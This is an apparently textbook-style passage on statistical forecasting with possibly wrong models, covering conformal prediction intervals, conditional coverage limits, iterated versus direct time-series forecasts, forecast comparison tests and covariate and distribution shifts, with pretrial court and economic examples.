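A 2026 review, *Man and machine*, concludes that existing risk assessment instruments have predictive power, but that field studies rarely discuss distortions such as sampling bias. It rates studies of failures to appear as more reliable than studies of reoffending, because many crimes never reach the police, while a court knows who appeared. It still finds the overall evidence limited. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes selective labels as the core difficulty in such evaluations, because the data come from the system that the new one is meant to improve.

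Courts still use much simpler tools than the kernel model. New York City's pretrial agency bases its release recommendations on eight factors, and it updated the court attendance data behind them in March 2026, according to CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026).

A randomized trial can test whether giving judges a forecast affects their decisions and the number of court dates that defendants miss. *Triage Score* (2026) describes one in Utah, part of a series at several sites, that studied the effect of giving judges a risk score called the PSA shortly after an arrest. One of its main outcomes is whether the court later issued a warrant because the defendant had missed a required date. Random assignment makes cases with and without the score comparable, so differences in outcomes can be used to estimate the score's effect. The trial cannot show whether a particular detained defendant would have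 come to court. The judges in Utah made their first decision from paper files, without a live hearing, so they could not respond to a defendant's manner or spoken answers. That removes one source of unrecorded information, although the files may still contain details that the score leaves out.

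## Prediction intervals that do not need a correct model

Held-out cases show how large a model's errors are on average. People who use forecasts often also want a range, such as one that will probably contain the number of charges a defendant faces. A 90% prediction interval is a range that should contain the new response 90% of the time. Textbook methods for computing these intervals assume the model is correct, but a forecaster can get the same average guarantee without that assumption.

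### Intervals for the line and for the response

A forecaster can put two kinds of interval around a fitted line's forecast at x. The first is a confidence interval for β(P)'x, the value of the best line at that point. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the distance from the best line to the true surface, η(x), stays the same. In the earlier example, where Y is X² and X is uniform on (0, 1), a million cases would give a 95% confidence interval at x = 0 only about 0.0007 wide. That interval would lie close to −1/6, although the response there is always 0.

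An interval for μ(x) itself would avoid this problem, but Barber showed that for yes-or-no responses such an interval cannot be short without further assumptions. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) similarly finds that the conditional median is as hard to estimate with an interval as the response. A forecaster may as well predict the response, which has the advantage of eventually being observed.

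The textbook prediction interval for a new response is

β̂'x ± K σ̂ √(1 + x'(ΣXᵢXᵢ')⁻¹x),

where σ̂ is the typical size of a residual and the square root allows for estimation error. For 90% coverage in a large sample, K is 1.645, a value taken from the Gaussian distribution. If the surface is linear and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, the interval contains the response 90% of the time at every x. Under a misspecified model, the error at x is η(x) + ε. The interval then has the wrong centre, and its width reflects the average size of the errors in the whole population instead of their size at x.

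Even the average coverage can be wrong. In the X² example, the typical residual is 0.0745. A textbook 50% interval uses K = 0.674, which gives a half-width of 0.050, but only 37% of responses lie that close to the line. The 90% interval happens to be nearly right, covering 91% of responses.

In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk and colleagues keep the formula but choose K from the data, so that the desired share of training cases falls inside their own intervals. In the example, this raises K for the 50% interval to 0.87. As the sample grows, coverage for future cases from the same P approaches the intended level, even if the model is wrong.

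In small samples this calibration can make the intervals too narrow, because the model was fitted to the same cases that set K. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals based on training residuals can fall far short of their intended coverage. In the earlier example with 50 cases and 20 predictors, the mean squared error was 0.60 in the fitting sample and 1.69 for new cases. An interval of constant width that contained 90% of the training responses would contain only about two thirds of new ones. Berk and colleagues suggest calibrating by cross-validation when the number of predictors is large relative to the number of cases.

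### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed, gives an exact guarantee in samples of any size. The simplest version divides the data in two:

1. Fit any forecasting function f̂ to the first part.
2. For each case in the second part, the calibration set, compute the absolute residual |Y − f̂(X)|.
3. Sort these residuals. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
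4. For a new case at x, report f̂(x) plus or minus that residual.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest residual.

The proof needs only that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The function f̂ came from other data, so applying it to all 100 cases gives absolute residuals that are exchangeable too. The new case's residual is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage.

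The argument does not depend on the true surface, so f̂ can be a straight line, a random forest or a guess. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α, and if there are no ties it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine calibration cases, a 90% interval is infinitely long because k is larger than the number of residuals.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A court calibrates once and then uses the result for a year, so it may care more about the coverage from its own calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and no ties, that coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, under which the coverage from n calibration cases falls below 1 − α − γ with probability at most e^(−2nγ²). With 1,000 calibration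 cases, a court can therefore be 95% confident that its nominal 90% intervals cover at least 86% of new cases.

Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. To decide whether a value y belongs in the interval at x, the forecaster adds the imaginary case (x, y) to the sample, refits the model, and keeps y unless its residual is among the largest. In one of Lei and colleagues' simulations, the full method took about a thousand times as long as the split method.

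They also compared both methods with textbook intervals, using least squares each time, with 100 cases and 10 predictors. All the intervals had a target of 90%. Each cell gives the average coverage and length:

| Simulated population | Textbook | Full conformal | Split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surface, Gaussian noise | 90.0%, 3.48 | 90.4%, 3.53 | 90.5%, 3.84 |
| Curved surface, noise with extreme values | 93.3%, 8.71 | 91.5%, 6.59 | 89.8%, 7.38 |
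| Linear surface, noise with extreme values and unequal size | 94.3%, 33.9 | 90.4%, 20.6 | 89.6%, 24.9 |

When the model was correct, the conformal intervals were slightly longer than the textbook ones. In the other two populations, the textbook intervals were considerably longer than the conformal ones and covered the outcome more often than intended. The split conformal intervals were longer than the full conformal ones in all three populations because they used only half the cases for fitting.

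### Marginal and conditional coverage

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the share of all new cases whose response falls inside the interval. Conditional coverage is the share among cases with one particular x, and it can be very different.

In the X² example with a large sample, the fitted line is close to −1/6 + x, and the 90% half-width is close to 0.119. The line misses the curve by this much at x = 0.05 and x = 0.95. The interval always contains the response between those points and never does outside them, so the conditional coverage is either 100% or zero, even though the marginal coverage is 90%. More data would not help, because the line already has its best slope and the half-width is already correct for the population.

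*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Greater accuracy for older patients would raise the overall rate without helping the younger ones.

Coverage can be uneven even when the model is exactly right. Suppose a court knows that 25% of defendants with no missed hearings fail to appear, 40% of those with one, and 55% of those with two, and uses these figures as its forecasts. In the invented population of 1,000 defendants, the absolute residual is at most 0.60 for 900 people. It is 0.75 for the other 100, who had no missed hearings but failed to appear. A half-width of 0.60 therefore gives 90% marginal coverage. For defendants with no missed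 hearings, the interval contains 0 but not 1, so it amounts to a prediction that they will appear, which is right 75% of the time. For everyone else, it contains both 0 and 1, so it always covers the outcome but doesn't help the court predict it.

### Why conditional coverage is impossible in general

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution when the predictors are continuous. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage at every x. Around any point x, we can choose a neighbourhood so small that the sample almost certainly contains no case from it. If we change P so that the response in that neighbourhood always equals some number y, the sample is almost certainly unaffected. The method then gives the same intervals as before, but those in the neighbourhood must now contain y at least 90% of the time. Since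 y could be any number, the interval at x must contain each number with a probability of at least about 90%, so its expected length is infinite.

Conditional coverage is possible at predictor values that many defendants share, because the sample then contains evidence about those values.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. It requires 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals that cover 99.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one such group, the intervals miss at most 5% of it. But for Gaussian noise with constant variance, a 99.5% interval is 43% longer than a 95% interval. Their main theorem shows that with continuous predictors, no method can do much better than this.

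The difficulty comes from allowing every possible group, including collections of people who have nothing in common. Barber and colleagues show that intervals can be short again if the groups come from a simple enough family, such as the sets of patients within some distance of a given patient, and the sample is large compared with the family's complexity.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

The simplest remedy is to choose separate groups in advance and calibrate within each. In the X² example, take the groups to be x below 0.1, x from 0.1 to 0.9, and x above 0.9. With a large calibration set, the half-widths are:

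| Group | Half-width | Where the interval misses |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0.1 | 0.157 | Below 0.01 |
| x from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.082 | Between 0.46 and 0.54 |
| x above 0.9 | 0.157 | Above 0.99 |

Each group now has 90% coverage, and the average half-width falls from 0.119 to 0.097. But at x = 0.5, where the single interval always contained the outcome, coverage is now zero. Finer groups would spread the misses more evenly, but each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% interval of finite length, and many more for a stable one.

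Groups often overlap, as "under 25" and "charged with a drug offence" do. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle this by restating the goal. Let C be 1 if the interval contains the response and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage equals 90% at every x exactly when

E[f(X)(C − 0.9)] = 0

for every function f of the predictors. No method can promise this for all functions, so the forecaster picks a limited class. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it contains an indicator for each of several groups, the condition is 90% coverage in each group, and the groups may overlap.

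To satisfy this requirement, the method replaces the single ranked residual with a threshold that varies with x. The threshold is a linear combination of the chosen functions, fitted by quantile regression, which minimizes an asymmetric loss that is smallest on average when the forecast is a quantile. The fit includes the new case, trying each possible response in turn. At the minimum, no small change in a coefficient reduces the loss, so the product of C − 0.9 and any of the chosen functions must average roughly zero over the sample and the new case, much as the residuals of a least-squares line average zero when multiplied by a predictor. Because the sample and the new case are exchangeable, the expected value of this product for the new case is also roughly zero.

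The coverage in each group is at least 90%. If the residuals have a continuous distribution, coverage exceeds 90% by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 999 calibration cases, five groups and a group that contains a tenth of the population, coverage lies between 90% and 95%. Adding a small random element to the intervals makes the coverage exactly 90%. In simulations, ordinary quantile regression, which leaves the new case out of the fit, had noticeably too little coverage when there was one function for every 10 or 20 cases.

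The same theorem applies to populations reweighted by any nonnegative function in the class, so the coverage guarantee also holds under some changes in the mix of defendants. If the class is too rich for exact coverage, Gibbs and colleagues estimate how far the coverage will be from its target under each reweighting.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the response as well as the predictors, such as young defendants who turn out to face more than ten charges. Its guarantee is approximate, and the possible error is larger for rare groups.

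### Guarantees for most cases or near one case

A forecaster who does not know which groups matter can try to limit how unevenly the misses fall. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of x and control its overall size, mainly its root mean square, instead of its average. The single interval in the X² example has a miss rate of 1 for a tenth of cases and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.10 and the root mean square is 0.32. Limiting the root mean square to 0.10 would allow a miss rate of 1 for at most 1% of cases. The method has an exact guarantee for every distribution because it controls the miss rate averaged over a neighbourhood of each point, not the miss rate at the point itself.

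Marginal coverage limits how many cases can have poor conditional coverage. If 5% of responses fall outside their intervals, at most a tenth of cases can have a miss rate of 50% or more, since a larger share would push the overall miss rate above 5%. Colombo states this as a general bound that needs no assumptions about the distribution. The bound cannot be improved without further information. In the X² example, the overall miss rate is 10% and exactly a tenth of cases have no coverage, which is the most the bound allows.

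Colombo also derives a tighter bound from the variance of the conditional coverage. If the variance is 0.01 and the marginal coverage is 95%, at least nine tenths of cases have conditional coverage of 65% or more, compared with 50% under the first bound. In tests on four datasets, the estimated variances were mostly between 0.007 and 0.015, but much of this may be due to chance. He estimates the coverage at a point by counting how often the intervals contain the responses of a few nearby cases, and with 500 cases his rule uses six neighbours. With six neighbours, the estimated variance would be about 0.008 even if the true coverage were 95% everywhere. The version of the bound for estimated variances also requires a known limit on the estimation error, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

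Other methods focus on one point of interest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration cases near that point and guarantees coverage for a new case drawn from around it. The forecaster must recompute the whole set of intervals for each new point. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) obtains a lower bound on coverage at the point itself, but only under conditions on how the distribution of the response behaves nearby. These conditions rule out the sudden jump that makes the general problem impossible.

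### Better approximations and shorter intervals

Conformal intervals are valid even around a bad forecast, but they are long. In the X² example, forecasting the mean of 1/3 for every case gives a 90% half-width of 0.477. The best line reduces the half-width to 0.119, and a formula that includes x² reduces it to zero. All three sets of intervals have marginal coverage of at least 90%.

Reducing estimation error helps in the same way. Lei and colleagues simulated a linear surface with 490 predictors and 500 cases. Full conformal intervals had an average length of 8.05 around a least-squares fit and 3.35 around a ridge regression fit, with 90.3% coverage in both cases.

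When there is a lot of noise, a modest approximation gap has little effect on the intervals. In the earlier population, a forecaster left out a predictor X₂ with a coefficient of 0.2, and the noise had variance 1. In a large sample, the 90% half-width is 1.645 for the correct model and 1.678 for the smaller one. The smaller model's conditional coverage also stays fairly even. When X₂ = 2, its forecasts are too low by 0.4, but the intervals still contain the response 88% of the time. The X² example is extreme because it has no noise, so the line's errors are completely predictable from x.

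Lei and colleagues prove that split conformal intervals approach the shortest possible intervals with correct conditional coverage if the fitted function converges to μ and the noise is symmetric, most concentrated around zero and distributed in the same way at every x. These assumptions about the surface and the noise bring back much of what the marginal guarantee avoided. If they fail, the forecaster loses the conditional coverage and the optimal length but keeps the marginal coverage.

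If the noise varies in size, a better estimate of μ is not enough, as the court example showed. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to adapt the intervals. One changes the score that the method ranks, for instance by measuring how far a response lies outside a fitted range of quantiles. The other keeps the score but gives nearby calibration cases more weight. Buja and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals in *Assumption Lean Regression*, which do not depend on a correct model, are not optimized for any particular location.

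### Predictive distributions

A forecaster can use the same ranking argument to produce a whole probability distribution for the new response. Vovk (2017), in *Universally consistent predictive distributions*, begins with a version that ignores the predictors. If 99 past responses are all different, they divide the number line into 100 gaps, and the next response is equally likely to fall in any of them. The forecaster therefore gives each gap a probability of 1%.

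The forecaster can use the predictors by adding each of 99 signed calibration residuals to the new forecast f̂(x), which again produces 99 points and 100 gaps. The range from the 5th point to the 95th is a 90% prediction interval. The same distribution gives the chance of more than ten charges to within one percentage point.

These probabilities are correct on average over all cases, but they can be badly wrong at a particular x. In the X² example, the distribution at x = 0 runs from about −0.25 to 0 and puts nearly all its probability below the true response of 0. More data would not correct this while the forecaster uses a straight line. Vovk proves that some more flexible versions keep the small-sample guarantee and, for every P, also approach the true conditional distribution of the response as the number of cases grows. The theorem does not give the number of cases this takes.

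## Time series and populations that change

The guarantees for held-out tests and conformal intervals assume that new cases come from the same population as old ones. Someone forecasting inflation from past inflation can't rely on that assumption. Each month's figure is related to earlier ones, so the cases are not independent, and the economy may change before the month being forecast.

### Stationarity instead of independent draws

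Buja and colleagues restrict their theory to independent draws and explicitly exclude time series. In their rejoinder, they add that their methods do not extend to autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own past values. Each response in an autoregression becomes a predictor for a later case, so an analyst cannot reweight the predictors without also affecting the responses. The analyst could reweight by date instead, which amounts to refitting the model around different times. A slope is then well-specified if it stays the same over time.

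Much of the framework still applies if the series is stationary, meaning that every stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution, whenever it begins. The values for January and February then have the same joint distribution as those for June and July, and that distribution can serve as P. If y(t) is the predictor and y(t+1) is the response, the slope of the best line is, as usual, their covariance divided by the variance of y(t).

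The dependence between observations must also weaken as the time between them grows, so that averages over a long series approach the expectations under P. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and records that same result every day. The series is stationary, but a million days of records give no more information about the coin than the first day does.

Even dependence that fades as values get further apart in time makes averages less precise, as in the probation example. If the correlation between values k months apart is 0.8ᵏ, the variance of the series' average is about (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what it would be with independent values. An average over 900 months is then about as precise as an average of 100 independent observations.

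Dependence also changes how forecasters should test their models. A random split could put March and May in the training data and April in the test set, which would make the test easier than real forecasting. Forecasters instead fit the model to data up to some date, forecast what comes next, and repeat this with later dates.

### Forecasting two steps ahead

Suppose a series follows

y(t) = e(t) + e(t−1),

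where the shocks e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of y is 2, neighbouring values have covariance 1, and values further apart are unrelated. The best line for forecasting y(t+1) from y(t) is therefore 0.5y(t).

A forecaster who needs y(t+2) can apply this line twice, which gives 0.25y(t). This is an iterated forecast. A direct forecast comes from regressing y(t+2) on y(t), and since the two are unrelated, it is 0. The expected squared errors are

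- 2 + 0.25² × 2 = 2.125 for the iterated forecast, and
- 2 for the direct forecast.

If the shocks are Gaussian, 0.5y(t) is exactly the conditional expectation of y(t+1) given y(t), so the one-step model has no approximation gap. The iterated forecast is wrong because it assumes that y(t) is irrelevant to y(t+2) once y(t+1) is known. Only e(t+1) carries over from y(t+1) into y(t+2), and y(t) is informative about e(t+1) once y(t+1) is known. If y(t) was high, a high y(t+1) probably comes more from the old shock e(t) and less from e(t+1).

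Using more lags reduces the error that iterating adds. Iterating the best linear one-step forecast from p lags adds p/(p + 1)³ to the two-step error, which is 0.125 with one lag, 0.032 with four and 0.005 with twelve.

Iterating has an advantage when the one-step model describes the whole process correctly, but the advantage can be small. Suppose y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + e(t+1), and the forecaster has n observations. In large samples, estimation adds about 1/n to the two-step error if she iterates and 1.75/n if she estimates the two-step coefficient directly. With 100 observations, these are 0.010 and 0.0175, so iterating reduces the error by about 0.0075. In the moving-average series above, where the one-step model is wrong, the extra errors with 100 observations are about 0.14 for iterating and 0.03 for the direct method, so iterating increases the error by about 0.11.

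*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for linear systems that evolve over time. If the forecaster observes the system's full state, iterating a one-step model gives the lowest error in large samples. The direct method needs a separate set of coefficients for every step ahead, so its estimation error grows faster with the horizon. But direct forecasts can have a much smaller bias when the forecaster sees only part of the state. The moving-average series is only partly observed in this sense, because the forecaster sees the sum of two shocks but not the shocks themselves.

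Economists had mostly expected direct forecasts to be more accurate, because they didn't believe a short autoregression was the correct model of an economy. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested this on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. The table shows the average ratio of the direct method's squared error to the iterated method's, so a number above 1 favours iterating.

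| Series | Lags | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135 series) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For most series, iterating was at least as good as forecasting directly, and its advantage grew with the horizon. Direct forecasts clearly helped only for prices, wages and money, and only with four lags. In a tenth of those series, they reduced the 12-month error by at least 43%. Marcellino and colleagues found that the price and wage series where direct forecasts helped most had a large moving-average component, as in the example above. The best forecast then depends on values from far back, which a model with four lags leaves out.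 Using twelve lags removed nearly all of the direct method's advantage.

The other autoregressions were probably wrong too, but apparently not by enough to outweigh the extra estimation error of the direct method. Marcellino and colleagues found that the direct forecasts improved slightly relative to the iterated ones in the second half of the test period, when the models had more data to learn from. This fits the explanation, since estimation error shrinks with more data and bias does not.

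Neither iterated nor direct forecasting is always better. According to *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, the choice depends on the sample size, the horizon, the unknown process generating the data and how the forecaster selects the lags. It can also depend on the predictors. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) iterates five standard volatility models, citing the 2006 results, but uses direct forecasts for three others. Those three have extra predictors, such as sudden jumps in prices, and iterating would require another model to forecast each extra predictor.

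### Comparing forecasts when both models may be wrong

A forecaster choosing between two methods needs to know whether a difference in their past errors is due to more than chance. In 1996 the econometrician Kenneth West developed tests that compare two models at the parameter values their estimates converge to. These tests compare each model's best approximation and ignore estimation error, so they tend to favour a correct model with many coefficients even if a simpler, wrong model forecasts better in the samples available.

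Giacomini and White designed the tests in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006) for models that may be misspecified. As they explain in an earlier version (2003), they compare forecasting methods instead of models. A method includes the model, the estimation procedure, and the choice of past data. The forecaster fits both methods to the latest m observations, forecasts the next one with each, and records the difference in loss, ΔL. She then moves one period forward and repeats these steps. Because m stays fixed, estimation error never disappears from the comparison.

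The null hypothesis is that

E[ΔL(t+1) | information at time t] = 0,

so that nobody could have predicted which method would do better next. For one-step forecasts, the simplest test statistic is the sum of the differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With 100 forecasts, an average difference of 0.1 and a root mean square of 0.5, it equals 10/5 = 2, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The forecaster can also multiply each difference by something known at the time, such as whether the economy was in recession, to test whether one method does better in those conditions. If it does, she can regress ΔL on the same information and use the method with the lower predicted loss next time.

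These tests do not require stationarity, and they apply to almost any forecasting method that uses a limited window of data. In the 2003 version, Giacomini and White used them on three methods that condense a large set of US economic variables into a few predictors. For price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from a simple autoregression. For measures of real activity, such as output and employment, a Bayesian method that shrinks the coefficients seemed best.

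Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that the null hypothesis cannot be true in the situations where economists use it. For two forecasts f and g under squared error,

(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g).

If the forecasts f and g differ, the difference in their squared errors has a conditional expectation of zero only if the conditional expectation of y is halfway between them. But f and g depend on estimation errors from a particular window of data, and there is no reason for the economy to follow their midpoint. Giacomini and White had used this midpoint condition to create artificial data for checking their test. Zhu and Timmermann also show that the null fails for processes with a long memory, including moving averages, because the expected outcome then depends on data from before the window.

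Forecasters could still use the test to check whether two methods are equally accurate on average. But the simple statistic treats the loss differences as uncorrelated, and overlapping estimation windows make them correlated. In simulations with very skewed noise, 100 forecasts and windows of three observations, the test rejected a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy 53% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test that splits the differences into two blocks and compares the blocks' averages rejected it 12% of the time, and came close to 5% when the noise was less skewed. That test requires stationary loss differences and has only one degree of freedom, so it will detect only very consistent advantages.

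The objection undermines the test's significance levels more than it undermines the idea of comparing whole methods. A forecaster can still predict which method will do better next and check that prediction against later outcomes.

Some methods are useful only occasionally. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) notes that the standard tests compare only the methods' average performance over the whole sample. It extends a 2010 test by Giacomini and Barbara Rossi, which detects periods when one method performed better, to periods as short as six to twelve months.

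### New predictor values and the same surface

Even if cases are independent, next year's may come from a different population. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes but the response at each predictor value behaves as before. In the X² example, the line fitted on (0, 1) does badly if X is later uniform on (0, 2):

| Line | Expected squared error on (0, 2) |
|---|---|
| Fitted on (0, 1): −1/6 + x | 0.672 |
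| Refitted on (0, 2): −2/3 + 2x | 0.089 |

A correct formula, which here would include x², has the same target on both ranges and no error on either. Part of the old line's error, 0.583, is the mean squared distance between the old and new lines, and refitting removes it. The rest is the new approximation gap.

If the forecaster knows how the distribution of the predictors has changed, she may be able to find the new best line without any new responses. She can reweight the old cases to imitate the new population, much as she reweighted them to test for misspecification. In this method, called importance weighting, each old case gets the weight w(x), the new density of the predictors divided by the old one. Minimizing the weighted loss then leads to the best approximation for the new population.

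For example, suppose X was uniform on (0, 1) and now has density 2x on the same range, so large values are more common. The weight is 2x. Under the new density, the means of X and X² are 2/3 and 1/2, the variance of X is 1/18, and the covariance of X and X² is 1/15. The slope is therefore 18/15 = 1.2, and the new line is −0.3 + 1.2x. In the new population, the new line has an expected squared error of 1/300, compared with 1/180 for the old line.

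The forecaster must also weight the held-out cases. On unweighted old data, the new line has an error of 0.010 and the old line has an error of 0.0056, so she would keep the old line even though it predicts new data less accurately.

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few cases count for more. A common measure of this loss is the number of cases divided by the average of w². With density 2x, 100 weighted cases are equivalent to about 75 unweighted ones. With density 10x⁹, which puts most new cases close to 1, they are equivalent to about 19.

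Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that in large samples the best weight is the density ratio if the model is wrong and equal weights if it is correct. In moderate samples the best weights lie between these two, and the paper gives a criterion for choosing them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems with a correct model, no method can improve on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if it uses data from the new population. Weighting is worthwhile when the model is wrong, but that paper's guarantee requires a bounded density ratio.

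The move from (0, 1) to (0, 2) has no such limit, because the old data contain no cases above 1 to weight. The forecaster could give nearly all the weight to cases close to 1, which would produce a line near 2x − 1. If the true surface continues as x² above 1, this reduces the error on (0, 2) from 0.672 to 0.200. If the surface is instead flat above 1, the new line has an error of 0.767, compared with 0.100 for the original line, and the formula x² would also fail. The old data would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show which line to use.

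### When the response changes

Covariate shift assumes that only the predictors' distribution changes, but whether this holds can depend on which predictors are recorded. In the invented court population, half of the defendants with one missed hearing had transport. Suppose a bus route closes and only a fifth still have it. The failure rate for this group rises from 40% to 46%, even though the rates with and without transport are still 30% and 50%. This is covariate shift if the court records transport. If it doesn't, the failure rate changes among defendants with the same record, and reweighting by missed hearings would not correct for that.

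Giacomini and White list new laws, new technology, and changes in how agencies define and measure variables among the possible sources of change in economic series. They think it implausible that economic relations are the same today as they were twenty, or even five, years ago. They also cite Michael Clements and David Hendry, who concluded in books from 1998 and 1999 that systematic forecast failure in economics comes mainly from changes in the process that generates the series.

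Clements and Hendry paid special attention to location shifts, in which the level around which a series moves changes. Suppose that

y(t+1) = μ + 0.5(y(t) − μ) + e(t+1),

where the noise has variance 1. A forecaster has learned this model exactly while μ was 0, so she forecasts 0.5y(t). Then μ jumps to 4. The correct forecast is now 2 + 0.5y(t), so hers are too low by 2 in every period until she changes the model. Her expected squared error rises from 1 to 5.

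A naive forecast that repeats the last value has an error of 1.33 before the jump. It is too low by an average of 2 in the first period after the jump, then 1, then 0.5, and its error soon returns to about 1.33. The naive model was always wrong, but after the jump it forecasts much better than the model that used to be correct.

A change in the slope can do much less damage. If μ stays at 0 and the slope falls from 0.5 to 0, the original model's error rises only to 1.25, and its forecasts are still right on average. A forecaster can sometimes correct for a location shift by adding the average of her recent errors to each new forecast, but she first needs enough errors to distinguish a shift from chance.

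### Many small random changes

A court may see small changes in every group of defendants without any single cause. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) models this by dividing the population into many equally likely pieces and multiplying the probability of each by its own random number. This makes some kinds of case a little more common and others a little less, which changes the distributions of both predictors and responses.

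These changes have an effect similar to sampling error, except that collecting more old data does not reduce it. Let v be the variance of the random multipliers (scaled to average 1) divided by the number of pieces. If a court uses n cases from last year to estimate a rate for this year, and the shift between the years follows this model, the variance of its error is roughly

σ²(1/n + v),

where σ² is the variance of the response. Take a failure rate of 0.40, so that σ² is 0.24, and let v be 0.001. The typical error is 2.2 percentage points with 1,000 cases and still 1.5 points with a million. The usual standard error for a million cases would be 0.05 points.

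Rates shift more in smaller groups. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, the random shift in its rate has variance σ²v/s, where σ² is now the variance within the group. If a group contained a tenth of all defendants and had the same failure rate of 0.40, its rate would typically shift by 4.9 percentage points.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler weight each dataset as a whole, because weights for individual cases can be unstable or undefined under such shifts. In one application, they forecast incomes in Texas and Washington State from data on California and Puerto Rico. Their method's error stayed low after they added the Puerto Rican data, and the method was more robust than equal weighting or importance weighting.

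The same model can guide a forecaster who has to decide how much old data to use. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, choose weights for past periods that minimize the sum of two terms. One measures how far the weighted past differs from the next period, and the other measures sampling error. Suppose a court has two past years with n cases each, and the random changes have a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next and 0.25 over two years. Let r be 1/(nv), the ratio of sampling variance to shift variance. The best weight for the latest year is then

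(1.5 + 2r)/(2 + 4r).

This is 75% when the files are so large that sampling error is negligible, 58% when both kinds of variance are equal, and close to 50% when the files are very small. Jeong and colleagues derive several common practices as special cases, including pooling all the data and giving exponentially less weight to older periods. Their method forecast stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides better than the standard weighting schemes did.

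They intend the model for the changes that remain after the forecaster has dealt with trends, seasons and identifiable breaks, not for a location shift that affects every case in the same direction. They also call the independence of the random multipliers a strong assumption. This assumption is perhaps most natural for replications of a study at several sites, where, according to *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), small unintended differences in participants and procedures are inevitable. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) applies the model when a forecaster has individual records from one population but only summary figures from the population of interest. The paper also points to diagnostics that can test the model's assumptions on real data.

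### Weak signals in financial markets

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that stock returns are so noisy that models rarely explain more than 5% of their variance, and that the link between returns and economic predictors tends to change over time. He asks when a complex model does better than a forecast of zero.

A forecast of zero is hard to beat when predictors explain little of the variance. Suppose 20 predictors together explain 1% of the variance of monthly returns. With n months of data, least squares adds an estimation error of about 20 × 0.99/n, as a fraction of that variance, while forecasting zero loses only the 0.01 that the predictors could have explained. The regression therefore needs about 1,980 months of data, or 165 years, to do as well as zero. Zero is even harder to beat when coefficients change. If a predictor's true coefficient falls by half,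 even a perfect estimate of the old value does no better than zero, because both are equally far from the new value.

Laguerre studies ridge regression on a large number of random transformations of the predictors, a method closely related to neural networks. He derives how high the signal-to-noise ratio must be for the model to beat a forecast of zero. If the penalty on large coefficients is too small, the model does worse than that forecast however strong the signal is. When the relationship between predictors and returns drifts, the model needs a stronger signal to beat the zero forecast. Using more random transformations makes the model more vulnerable to a signal that weakens after fitting.

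Stronger penalties protect against this, for the same reason that halving the old coefficient would have solved the problem in the example. Laguerre's theory gives the smallest penalty that guards against a given fall in the signal. He applied his method to the equity premium (the return on stocks above that of a safe asset) and reports that the resulting portfolios were substantially more valuable to an investor than a standard strategy of betting on short-term reversals.

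### Forecasts that change the outcome

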